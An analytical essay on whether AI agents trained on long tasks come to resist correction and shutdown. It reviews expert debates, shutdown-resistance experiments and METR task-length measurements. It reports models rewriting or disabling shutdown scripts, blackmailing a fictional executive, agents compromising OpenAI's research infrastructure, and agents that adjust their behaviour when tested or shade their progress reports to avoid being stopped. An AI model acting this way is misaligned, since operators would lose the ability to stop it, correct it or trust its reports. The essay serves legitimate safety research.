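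Whether an event counts as an obstacle depends on the agent's goal. One version of the migration agent described earlier might aim only to finish the migration, while another might aim to do whatever the engineer currently wants.

| Event | Aim: a finished migration | Aim: what the engineer currently wants |
|---|---|---|
| Some copied rows are corrupt | Repair them | Repair them |
| The login for the old database expires | Use any other login that works | Ask for a new login |
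| A reviewer rejects the plan | Look for a way past the reviewer | Change the plan |
| The engineer says stop | Carry on if possible | Stop |

The two agents handle corrupt rows the same way. Someone could watch them fix a thousand bugs and not be able to tell them apart, so it doesn't logically follow that an agent that works around bugs will also resist its operators. A good builder works around a late delivery of bricks but still stops work when the client cancels the extension. The agents' responses to the expired login and the rejected plan are better places to look for a difference, because people set up logins and reviews on purpose.

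The inference might still hold as a prediction about training. If training never includes a stop order, both agents earn the same scores, so training favours neither aim. If some runs do include one, and the score depends only on whether the migration is finished, agents that ignore the order score higher. Chin reports that Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has suggested that a milder form of this may already be happening. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding mostly rewards correct final answers, so it may teach models to work around obstacles, including some of their instructions.

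A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* argues more generally that a dangerous agent becomes likelier the more the training signal depends on outcomes and the longer the period over which developers measure them. An extreme case would be a system trained on a company's share price over years. Such a system would lose a great deal of reward if it were shut down, and it would have had plenty of practice at dealing with people who got in its way.

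Long tasks also make the distinction harder to draw because many of the ordinary obstacles in them are people. If the database team doesn't answer an email, the migration agent should send another. If the team says it can't give the agent access this week, the agent might reasonably ask for an exception. An agent that treated every refusal or delay as final would get very little done, so developers have to teach it to push back against some people some of the time. A chess program does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it because its inputs and actions are limited to the board, but a coding agent's actions may extend to the script that shuts it down.

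The available evidence counts against the claim that skill at long tasks necessarily brings resistance. When Palisade gave models maths problems with a shutdown warning, OpenAI's o3, in Chin's account, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. Claude and Gemini models followed the procedure almost every time under the same conditions. Chin concludes that the behaviour comes from particular training choices and is not built into language models. Similarly, the bug-fixing agents that Biyani and colleagues interrupted mostly stopped when they could verify who was asking. But these tests are far shorter than the projects the pessimists have in mind, so they provide little evidence about whether skill and resistance remain separate over a month of work.

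### What would count against the view

No experiment could refute the link between long tasks and wanting as Soares defines "wanting". Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, asked in the discussion of the post at what point Soares would change his mind. Another participant pointed to a test Soares had once proposed, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine ought to do, and see whether it arrives unaided at later ideas about directing such a machine towards human wishes indirectly. Soares himself said this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. A model could also pass it and still stop when told. A better test would be whether agents that overcome new kinds of obstacle over long projects also accept correction when it conflicts with what they are trying to do. A long record of agents doing both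 would be evidence against the last step of his argument, though he could reply that his warning concerns AI that has become much more capable since its training.

Cohen would relax the ban if there were a way to verify that an advanced agent would decline an opportunity to escape control. He doesn't accept good behaviour in tests as verification, for the reasons he gives about staged escapes, so he looks to theory instead. LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen* describes his research as mostly a search for agent designs that violate the assumptions of his own argument, "with some success". One such design is an agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about reward earned before the door opens. His position is hard to change by experiment, because he counts a failed test against an agent but doesn't count a passed test in its favour. This is reasonable for agents that can recognise a test,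 but a pass should count for something when an agent can't. Researchers can measure which agents recognise tests.

Chin's version is the easiest to test against evidence. In one staged test, models working with a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and several resorted to blackmail. Anthropic later reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by changing its training data. Chin takes this as proof that developers can, at least in a limited sense, train an agent to value human correction more highly, but leaves open whether the improvement would hold with longer tasks, higher stakes and less supervision.

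## The argument that long work needs no long-lasting goal

Soares argues that skill at finishing long jobs and attachment to finishing them are nearly the same trait. Paul Christiano disputed this in the 2023 discussion of Soares's post. He agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things, but he saw no compelling argument that skill at long tasks was the cause, and he thought the intuitions behind the claim were holding up poorly. If he is right, an agent could spend weeks on a database migration and still stop as readily as a chatbot, because its goal would come from its instructions, which people can change.

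### Finding actions and wanting outcomes

Christiano asked what happens when a system that is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" gets the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, the goal X came from the question, and the system need not want X at all. The chess program, which already wants things to a small degree by Soares's definition, will find strong moves for Black as readily as for White.

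Christiano pointed out that language models already met Soares's definition of wanting. A 2023 model that was connected to tools and asked to achieve X would often work around obstacles until it succeeded. He therefore found it unclear what Soares meant by saying those models didn't want much. Christiano said that people who had remarked on the absence of wants meant that the models didn't seem to have preferences about their training objective, or preferences that stayed the same over time.

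By Soares's definition, a system that completes a long task wanted to complete it. This definition alone doesn't show that such a system is dangerous. The arguments for danger also depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or test for it, but anyone can change a goal that comes from a prompt by writing another prompt. Christiano accused Soares of "sleight of hand" for using "want" both in a claim that is true by definition and in the substantial prediction that an AI that wants something will undermine its safety measures.

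This seems right as a criticism of the post, but it leaves open whether the agent would be easy to stop. Suppose the software around the migration agent keeps asking the model "What should happen next to finish the migration?", and the engineer's stop message arrives as one more line in a log. A model with no wants of its own could still answer that the agent should ignore the message, since that is the best way to finish. If the software replaces the question with the stop order, the same model will help wind the job down. So a model that serves any goal equally well is easy to stop only if the stop order changes the goal it is serving.

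Christiano still expected models to develop goals. He thought a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of contexts was particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward in training. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim. He thought this tendency grows with general competence, so a model that has mastered thousands of kinds of short tasks might be more worrying than one that can do a single long task.

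Christiano's 2023 replies count against one way AI could become dangerous, through longer tasks, but he clearly takes other ways seriously. As Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*, he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. According to the podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he also thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

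### A short-sighted employee with a far-sighted manager

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took Christiano's side, described a way to get long work done without a long-lasting goal. Soares had argued that nobody can write a complete plan for a messy project in advance, so a reasoner has to keep running throughout. Greenblatt replied that people can keep asking the reasoner for a good next action, and that it may care only about giving a good answer. He compared language-model agents to a short-sighted employee who cares about doing today's work well and will do whatever the manager asks tomorrow, while the manager cares how the year turns out and keeps redirecting the employee.

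The earlier worked example shows how much difference this could make. Six months of 40-hour weeks is 1,040 hours. At the same 1% hourly risk, an agent whose goal is the whole project can expect to lose about 941 hours of work, while an agent whose goal is only the current hour's work can expect to lose 36 seconds, so even a one-line edit to a shutdown script would gain it nothing.

Greenblatt also suggested training such an agent by having a person review an hour of its actions at a time and rate how good they look as steps towards a six-month objective. He thought the model would be far more likely to want actions that the reviewer would approve of than to want the six-month outcome. If reviewers mark down agents for ignoring stop orders, wanting approval would also give the model a reason to obey one partway through an hour, which a small stake alone does not.

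Rating each hour of work separately will sometimes favour a step that looks sensible over one that would have worked better in the end. Greenblatt accepted that this might make the agents less capable, but he didn't think anyone had shown that the loss would be immense. He added that training mostly on long-run results is very expensive, even when "long-run" means two hours.

Another participant objected to the comparison with companies, arguing that companies achieve long-term aims because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs, so there is plenty of wanting at every level. Greenblatt agreed, but said it was unclear that any of these wants had to be long-term, and that the danger depends a lot on how long-term they are. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, at least for the employee, but someone still has to hold the year-long aim. If the manager is a person,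 the arrangement is much like ordinary work, but if the manager is another AI model, that model has the long-lasting goal.

Greenblatt limited his claim to agents of the kind that existed in 2023. People had written the prompts and the surrounding software, and they could read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He said his argument would no longer be reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from large amounts of reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought this was likely to happen, because anyone willing to train a personal agent that way would gain a great deal from it. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more, which weakens Greenblatt's argument by his own standard.

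### Turner's prediction

In the discussion, Alex Turner, lead author of a paper proving that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown for perfectly optimal agents, did not think Soares's reasoning applied to language models. He predicted that AIs would be able to do tasks like writing books with foreshadowing "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness", and that most real-world agency would come from software that prompts a model to plan, act and review its work in a loop.

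He put numbers on a version of this claim. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If so, he thought it 85% likely that AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that such AIs would be able to do it by then.

The date passed a year ago, but there was never an agreed way to measure the half that matters for correction. One critic replied that defining "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement and would need real scientific progress, comparing it to the old struggle to say what separates living from nonliving matter. Turner answered that two people can settle a bet without a formal definition. They could ask a group of researchers to rate how much the system seems to want things, and leave the bet open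 if the answers are unclear. He also asked what observation had convinced Soares that GPT models did not want things, since it should serve as a measure.

Writing a novel was never a very good test of whether long work needs a long-lasting goal, because nothing interferes with the writing. Christiano noted that a model can decide on a later event, write it down and then plant the hints, which takes little persistence. Software is a harder test because servers fail and colleagues change their minds, and the strongest models can now do about a week of such work. Agents have therefore largely borne out the part of Turner's prediction about long tasks. Testing the other part requires finding out where the goal is. It might be in the agent's instructions and notes, or training might have put it in the model, where it would persist regardless of what people asked for.

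| What the tester changes | If the goal is in the instructions and notes | If the goal is in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a rollback on day three | Rolls back as well as a fresh agent would | Rolls back slowly, or leaves parts of the migration in place |
| Swaps in a different model and keeps the notes | Project continues much as before | Project changes direction |
| Wipes the notes and keeps the model | Project ends | Parts of the old aim return |
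| Gives the model an unrelated job | No trace of the old aim | The same aim turns up again |

The first row compares the agent with a fresh one because rolling back a half-finished migration is hard for any agent, so slowness alone would prove little. The last row comes closest to Turner's phrase about goals that hold across situations. Testers could run one model on hundreds of unrelated jobs and look for behavior that nobody requested in any of them, such as keeping logins it no longer needs. The evidence would favor Turner if agents kept doing week-long work and passed all four tests. It would favor Soares if the same unrequested aims kept appearing, and appeared more often in models that were better at long work.

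The tests would be much less informative if the agents recognised them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another of the Toronto lectures that AI systems can become aware they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. That weakens his 2023 reply, which relied partly on people being able to test for unwanted goals.

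### When the whole system is the agent

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended Soares's side. He said that current models do want things when suitably prompted and trained, especially inside software that runs them in a loop. Wanting is a matter of degree, and he expected later systems to have more of it. He pointed out that Soares's title linked long tasks with wanting, not with *hidden and uncontrollable* wanting. He thought that how far people could see and control the wants was a separate question that should come second.

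Another commenter makes a comparison with a calculator, which is plainly a tool but can be built into a larger machine that pursues an outcome. Whether the result is a tool depends on whether an observer considers the calculator alone or the whole machine. The migration software might call a model 5,000 times, and the model might remember nothing from one call to the next. If a file contains the instruction "continue until every table is copied" and a scheduler restarts the model whenever it halts, ending one call does very little to stop the work. The engineer is dealing with a system that persists despite interruptions, even if no single call involves a wish to persist.

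This still differs in practice from a model with a goal of its own, because the engineer can open the file, read the goal and change it, and can switch off the scheduler. Greenblatt argued that when people design the part that keeps redirecting the model, they understand it reasonably well. This becomes less true as agents take over the manager's role, which GPT-6 Astra partly did in Ronacher's weekend experiment. An agent that writes its own instructions for the next day may leave out the engineer's request to pause, or record it as a problem to solve, and the next session will start from that version.

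The two sides ended up closer than they began. Christiano said he would rather people read a post with the simpler warning that language-model agents already pursue goals, will become more competent, and would be increasingly frightening if their goals conflicted with people's. Kokotajlo replied that this was almost exactly what he had been telling people. He also agreed that an agent that wants only what its prompt asks for, in a way that people can see, would be very safe. His own research concerned what happens after that, for example if a model starts using euphemisms in its written reasoning about whether its aims match its developers'.

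Soares and Christiano still disagree about whether task length itself matters. If Soares is right, models pursue goals more as they become able to complete longer work, and those goals are unlikely to be exactly what anyone intended. If Christiano is right, length is a poor warning sign, and developers should look at what models learn from being rewarded in many different settings. A cap on task length might help if Soares is right, but it would do little about a model that learned to seek reward from thousands of ten-minute exercises.

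### From "survival would help" to "the agent will resist"

The philosophical objections in Thorstad's two papers of June 2026 don't depend on how language models work. Thorstad's paper on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end, separates two claims that are often presented as one. The first is that survival, money or power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though the money would help achieve many goals, so in this case the first claim holds and the second fails.

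The paper on shutdown applies this to an agent with a set of goals. Thorstad argues that staying on has to serve the whole set, not just one goal, and nobody can work out whether it does without knowing what the goals are and how much weight each has.

The balance between the agent's goals can still depend on how much work is left. Suppose the agent values each remaining hour of work at 1 and respecting a stop order at 50. It will stop if 40 hours are left but continue if 60 are. Having several goals therefore keeps an agent open to correction on a long project only if the weight it puts on respecting people grows with the project, or if it doesn't trade that respect against work at all. Many people treat promises roughly in the second way. Whether trained models treat stop orders that way is an empirical question that Thorstad's argument leaves open.

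Thorstad also criticises the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which counts how many ways of shuffling rewards favour staying on, because the count depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. In the earlier example with five states, four fifths of the shuffles favoured staying on. Replacing the single shutdown state with 21 harmless dormant ones, in which the agent does nothing, gives 25 states, and 84% of the shuffles then favour going dormant. The agent is no safer than before, because any sensible agent would value the 21 states much as it valued the one. This is a good objection to using the count as a forecast, but it does not affect the simpler calculation for an agent whose goal is already known.

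The disagreement over Thornley's theorems is about their condition that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that cares about people's wishes would violate this condition once someone has asked it to stop. But until someone asks, there is no request to respect, which is true for most of a long job. The agent could write a flattering progress report on day two and so never receive the order to stop that it would have obeyed on day three. An agent that cares about people's wishes in general might avoid this too, but that takes more than a readiness to obey requests.

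Both of Thorstad's papers criticise the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that the existing theorems and experiments fall well short of showing that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause such a catastrophe. He does not think sceptics would deny that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene. That weaker claim is the one that matters to the engineer with a half-finished migration, for whom an agent that delays stopping by an hour is already a problem.

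The experiments he reviews somewhat support Christiano's idea that the goal comes from the prompt. In a thirteen-model version of the maths test described earlier, an instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance from about 90% of runs to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs, but a statement that shutdown had priority over every other instruction reduced this to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, and also by telling them that a more capable system was going to replace them. An agent trying to survive would presumably have resisted more after being told it would be replaced.

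So the apparent attachment to staying on depended, in most of these models, largely on which instruction they treated as in force. Grok 4 shows that models differ in how easily a prompt redirects them. Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions about catastrophe from one harmless task, and the same caution applies to the reassuring results.

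## How long agents now work, and why firms want them to work longer

The maths exercises in those shutdown tests take minutes, whereas the database migration takes weeks. The arguments about long tasks matter more in practice as agents move from the first kind of work towards the second. The strongest models have a week-long horizon on benchmarks, but in everyday research at OpenAI, agents complete tasks of two to four hours without help a little under half the time. Firms still have strong reasons to leave agents running with fewer checks, mainly because human attention is expensive.

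### How METR measures task length

METR chose task length as its measure because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). At the time, models couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

METR times specialists in software, machine learning and security, who have about five years' experience on average and work as quickly as they can. About four people attempt a typical task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the task counts as 2.5 hours long instead of 3.7.

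METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as satisfying the marking program without doing the work, and change the score where necessary. For a model that cheats often, the estimate depends partly on how the reviewers score its suspicious runs.

The last step fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

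log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The predicted success rate is 50% at t = 2^(α/β), which is the model's time horizon. A hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on one-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks. For a firm that wants 80% reliability, the model's horizon is only 48 minutes.

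A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, but it often succeeds or fails consistently on a particular task of that length. When GPT-5's horizon was estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An engineer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised probably learns more from its record on similar jobs than from the length of the job.

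METR stresses that an agent's time horizon is not its running time, and an operator can stop an agent only while it is running. If an agent takes three hours to finish a task that would take a human employee forty, people have three hours to notice a mistake instead of a week.

### From under an hour to a working week

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with Thomas Kwa and others at METR, published the original estimates in March 2025. The best models then, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the researchers thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

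By January 2026 the newest models could do most of the tasks, so METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows estimates from the larger set. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
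| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The larger set left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. For models released since 2023, it shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131, so recent progress looked faster than METR had thought.

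Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra and other models had reached a working week, roughly the top of Cotra's range.

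A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the faster rate held for another year, the horizon would reach about ten working weeks, long enough for the migration.

### How far to trust the figures

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

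METR's calculation also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Such a bias would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower than it was.

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too. Measured times are hard to get because paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail.

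METR also had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, the results give little evidence of how long a task must be before the model starts to fail more often. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about four times the bottom, but for Opus 4.6 it is about twelve times. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects shorter estimates. Switching to the January task set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

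On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people is mostly a good guide to how hard it is for AI. But Nguyen and Fithian found that between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself, but they point out that nobody has grounds to assume the usual relationship between human time and AI difficulty will hold for much longer tasks.

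This matters for Soares's argument, which is about the ability to recover from setbacks. If there were another flat stretch between a day and a week, a model's horizon could grow from one to the other without the model getting much better at recovering. If the relationship were unusually steep there, the same increase would reflect a large gain in that ability. We can't tell which is true from task length alone.

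Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. For the November update, METR added some that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

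Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where success is quick to check, which probably explains much of the difference. It also means the longest horizons are in work where training can reward outcomes directly. The pessimists expect an agent to learn to treat people as obstacles under these conditions.

### Real work is messier

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform in everyday research. In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help in October, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs on inference code, the software that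 runs finished models. Monitoring, like the earlier example of checking a security certificate every morning, takes a long time but needs little planning.

If agents succeed at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, the task length at which they succeed half the time on this work is probably around two hours, or somewhat more. METR's November figure is a working week. Part of the difference comes from METR's tasks, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program marking it. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project. An employee who knows the code might do a METR "two-hour task" in much less time, so it is not the same amount of work as a two-hour task inside OpenAI.

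The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt, which does not fit the picture of an agent that keeps finding new ways round every obstacle, at least on open-ended work.

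The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimates a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and estimates that benchmark-based figures are 33 times the length OpenAI observes internally and 41 times the length Google does. These ratios imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend.

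Naam estimates each model's horizon from Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements directly, so errors in that conversion carry into the ratio. He lists other objections himself, including that Anthropic's models may be well ahead and that some of the tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every length, which makes an 80% threshold much harder to reach. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with Epoch's test and OpenAI's figures. The 50% comparison alone suggests a gap of more than tenfold.

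Agents that can't yet do a day's research alone still have people nearby who can correct them. OpenAI's earlier post from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reported that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours. Most of these interventions were presumably to get a stuck agent moving, but each one also gave somebody a chance to see that the agent was doing the wrong thing. As agents become more reliable, people will have fewer reasons to check on them, and firms will lose this form of oversight unless they decide to pay for it separately.

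### Why firms want fewer interruptions

Spending on agents inside OpenAI has risen quickly. OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, at list prices, and that one researcher in ten used more than $7,000. In the November post, the median was $2,400, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI's real costs are lower, and few firms would spend on this scale, but the figures show how much work people will hand over to agents when computing is readily available.

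Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for about 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, for every day a person worked. Researchers are also increasingly running four or more agents at once.

These totals don't show how long any one agent ran. Four agents working a little over six hours each would produce 25 hours of running time, and so would a hundred agents working 15 minutes each. The difference matters for correction because, by the earlier calculation, an agent rewarded by the hour has a far smaller stake in a 15-minute job than in a six-hour one. The hundred short jobs would also give people a hundred natural points to review the results, though nobody can review a hundred results a day with much care.

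A simple model shows why firms would like agents to ask for help less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each request takes a person five minutes, including the time to remember what the agent was doing, and that the person's time costs $100 an hour.

| How often each agent needs a person | Agents one person can oversee | Cost of attention per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 minutes | 4 | $25 |
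| Every 2 hours | 24 | About $4 |
| Every 8 hours | 96 | About $1 |

Nearly all the savings come from cutting very frequent requests. An agent that asks every two hours instead of every 20 minutes saves the firm about $21 an hour, while extending the interval to eight hours saves only another $3. A firm concerned only with the cost of supervision therefore gains little from removing the last few checks in a day. The gain is much greater for a firm short of people, because the eight-hour interval lets one person oversee 96 agents instead of 24. Research organisations with plenty of computing and few senior researchers are probably in this position.

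Waiting for replies also gives firms a reason to want agents that work longer on their own. If a person takes half an hour to reply, an agent that asks a question after every 20 minutes of work spends 60% of its time idle, and one that asks after every two hours of work spends 20%. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning. A firm that wants its agents to work overnight therefore has to let them make decisions they would otherwise refer to a person.

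The kinds of questions agents ask matter as much as how many they ask. An agent that asks permission to read a log file takes up attention its supervisor could have given to whether it may delete the old database. Letting agents settle the trivial questions could improve oversight if people use some of the time saved on the serious ones. In the model, firms have no particular reason to do so, because they gain more in the short run by using that time to oversee more agents.

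People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and choose which results to pursue. When OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of research activity, high-level planning was a minimal fraction. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs this direction has a person who expects to redirect it and will usually notice if it doesn't respond.

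### What an interruption costs

A firm that stops an agent halfway through a job loses more than the agent's time. If an engineer stops the migration on day three, somebody has to work out which of the two databases is correct for each table, other teams may have to wait, and a replacement agent may have to repeat work. At the median spending in OpenAI's November post, three lost days of computing cost $7,200. The engineer also has to explain the delay to whoever wanted the migration.

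Operators should therefore ask for more evidence before stopping a long job than a short one. Say an operator suspects that something is wrong with probability q, that letting a faulty job continue would cause harm H, and that stopping costs c. Stopping is worthwhile if

q × H > c

Suppose H is $200,000. If stopping a ten-minute repair costs $50, the operator should stop it once the chance that something is wrong reaches one in 4,000. If stopping the migration costs $10,000, that chance has to reach one in 20. An odd line in a log could therefore be reason enough to stop the repair but not the migration.

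The possible harm, H, may also grow with job length, since an agent that has worked for three days on two live databases can do more damage than one repairing a single file. If the possible harm in the migration were also 200 times larger, or $40 million, the threshold would again be one in 4,000. Longer work therefore makes the operator less willing to step in only where the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm that stopping prevents. This is probably true of most commercial work, because cancelling a migration is always expensive, while a $40 million disaster is possible only in some systems. The exceptions, such as agents with access to payment systems or to the training of other models, are the cases where a high threshold would be most dangerous.

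The unfinished work that makes stopping expensive for the firm is also the agent's stake in continuing. If the job has value only when complete, the firm's loss from stopping and the agent's stake are both highest near the end, so that is when the operator and the agent have the strongest reasons to let the job finish. In most cases it should finish. The problem arises when the operator ought to stop the agent but the evidence for stopping is still weak.

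An operator's reluctance to stop an agent reduces the agent's incentive to resist. If the hourly chance of a stop in the earlier worked example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold at which the agent benefits from disabling the off switch rises from 71 hours to 207. But this does not make agents safe, because an agent that has no reason to disable a switch nobody will use can still make mistakes that go uncorrected.

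Operators who check less often know less when they have to decide whether to stop the agent. After three days without checking, the engineer's estimates of q and c come mostly from the agent's own progress reports. The agent can influence the decision without lying, by accurately describing how much work a stop would waste and saying less about a problem it has not looked into. Operators could guard against this by estimating, before the job starts, what they would lose by stopping it, because at that point they don't yet depend on the agent for the figure.

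OpenAI's actions provide some evidence of what firms do. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. On 7 August it further restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

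According to OpenAI, computing for experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the week after the August restrictions. Computing for experiments on other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of this computing beforehand and that the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing is "valuable and flexible" and will shift to other uses when new controls arrive.

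This is evidence that a large interruption can cost a firm much less than it seems, as long as the firm has other work for the same machines. It applies less well to the migration, since the engineer can't use half a database for something else. The interruption also had a limited effect, because the computing went to models that the new restrictions did not cover, and the firm's experiments as a whole hardly slowed. An operator who stops one agent and gives its budget to another has corrected the first, but may not have reduced the risk by much.

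OpenAI acted after discovering a compromise, when q was already close to one, so the July episode does not show whether it would have shut down the same service on a one-in-twenty suspicion. The GPU figures also leave out release delays and any ground lost to competitors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, at the same time as the September figures, OpenAI's chief scientist published a post that called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In a voluntary slowdown, the first firm to slow down bears most of the loss. A rule that binds every firm would reduce that loss, so firms would need less evidence before they were willing to stop.

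## Whether agents resist stopping more as a task goes on

In the earlier payoff example, an agent's stake grows towards the end of a job if it is rewarded only for finishing, and shrinks if it is rewarded for every hour. Biyani and colleagues reported in October 2026 that resistance to stopping rose towards the end in one set of coding work, peaked in the middle of another and stayed flat in a third. The differences between models were larger than the effect of position in the task.

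### How the test worked

Biyani and colleagues drew 50 tasks or sessions at random from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains reported bugs in real software projects, which an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench 2 contains hard tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent.

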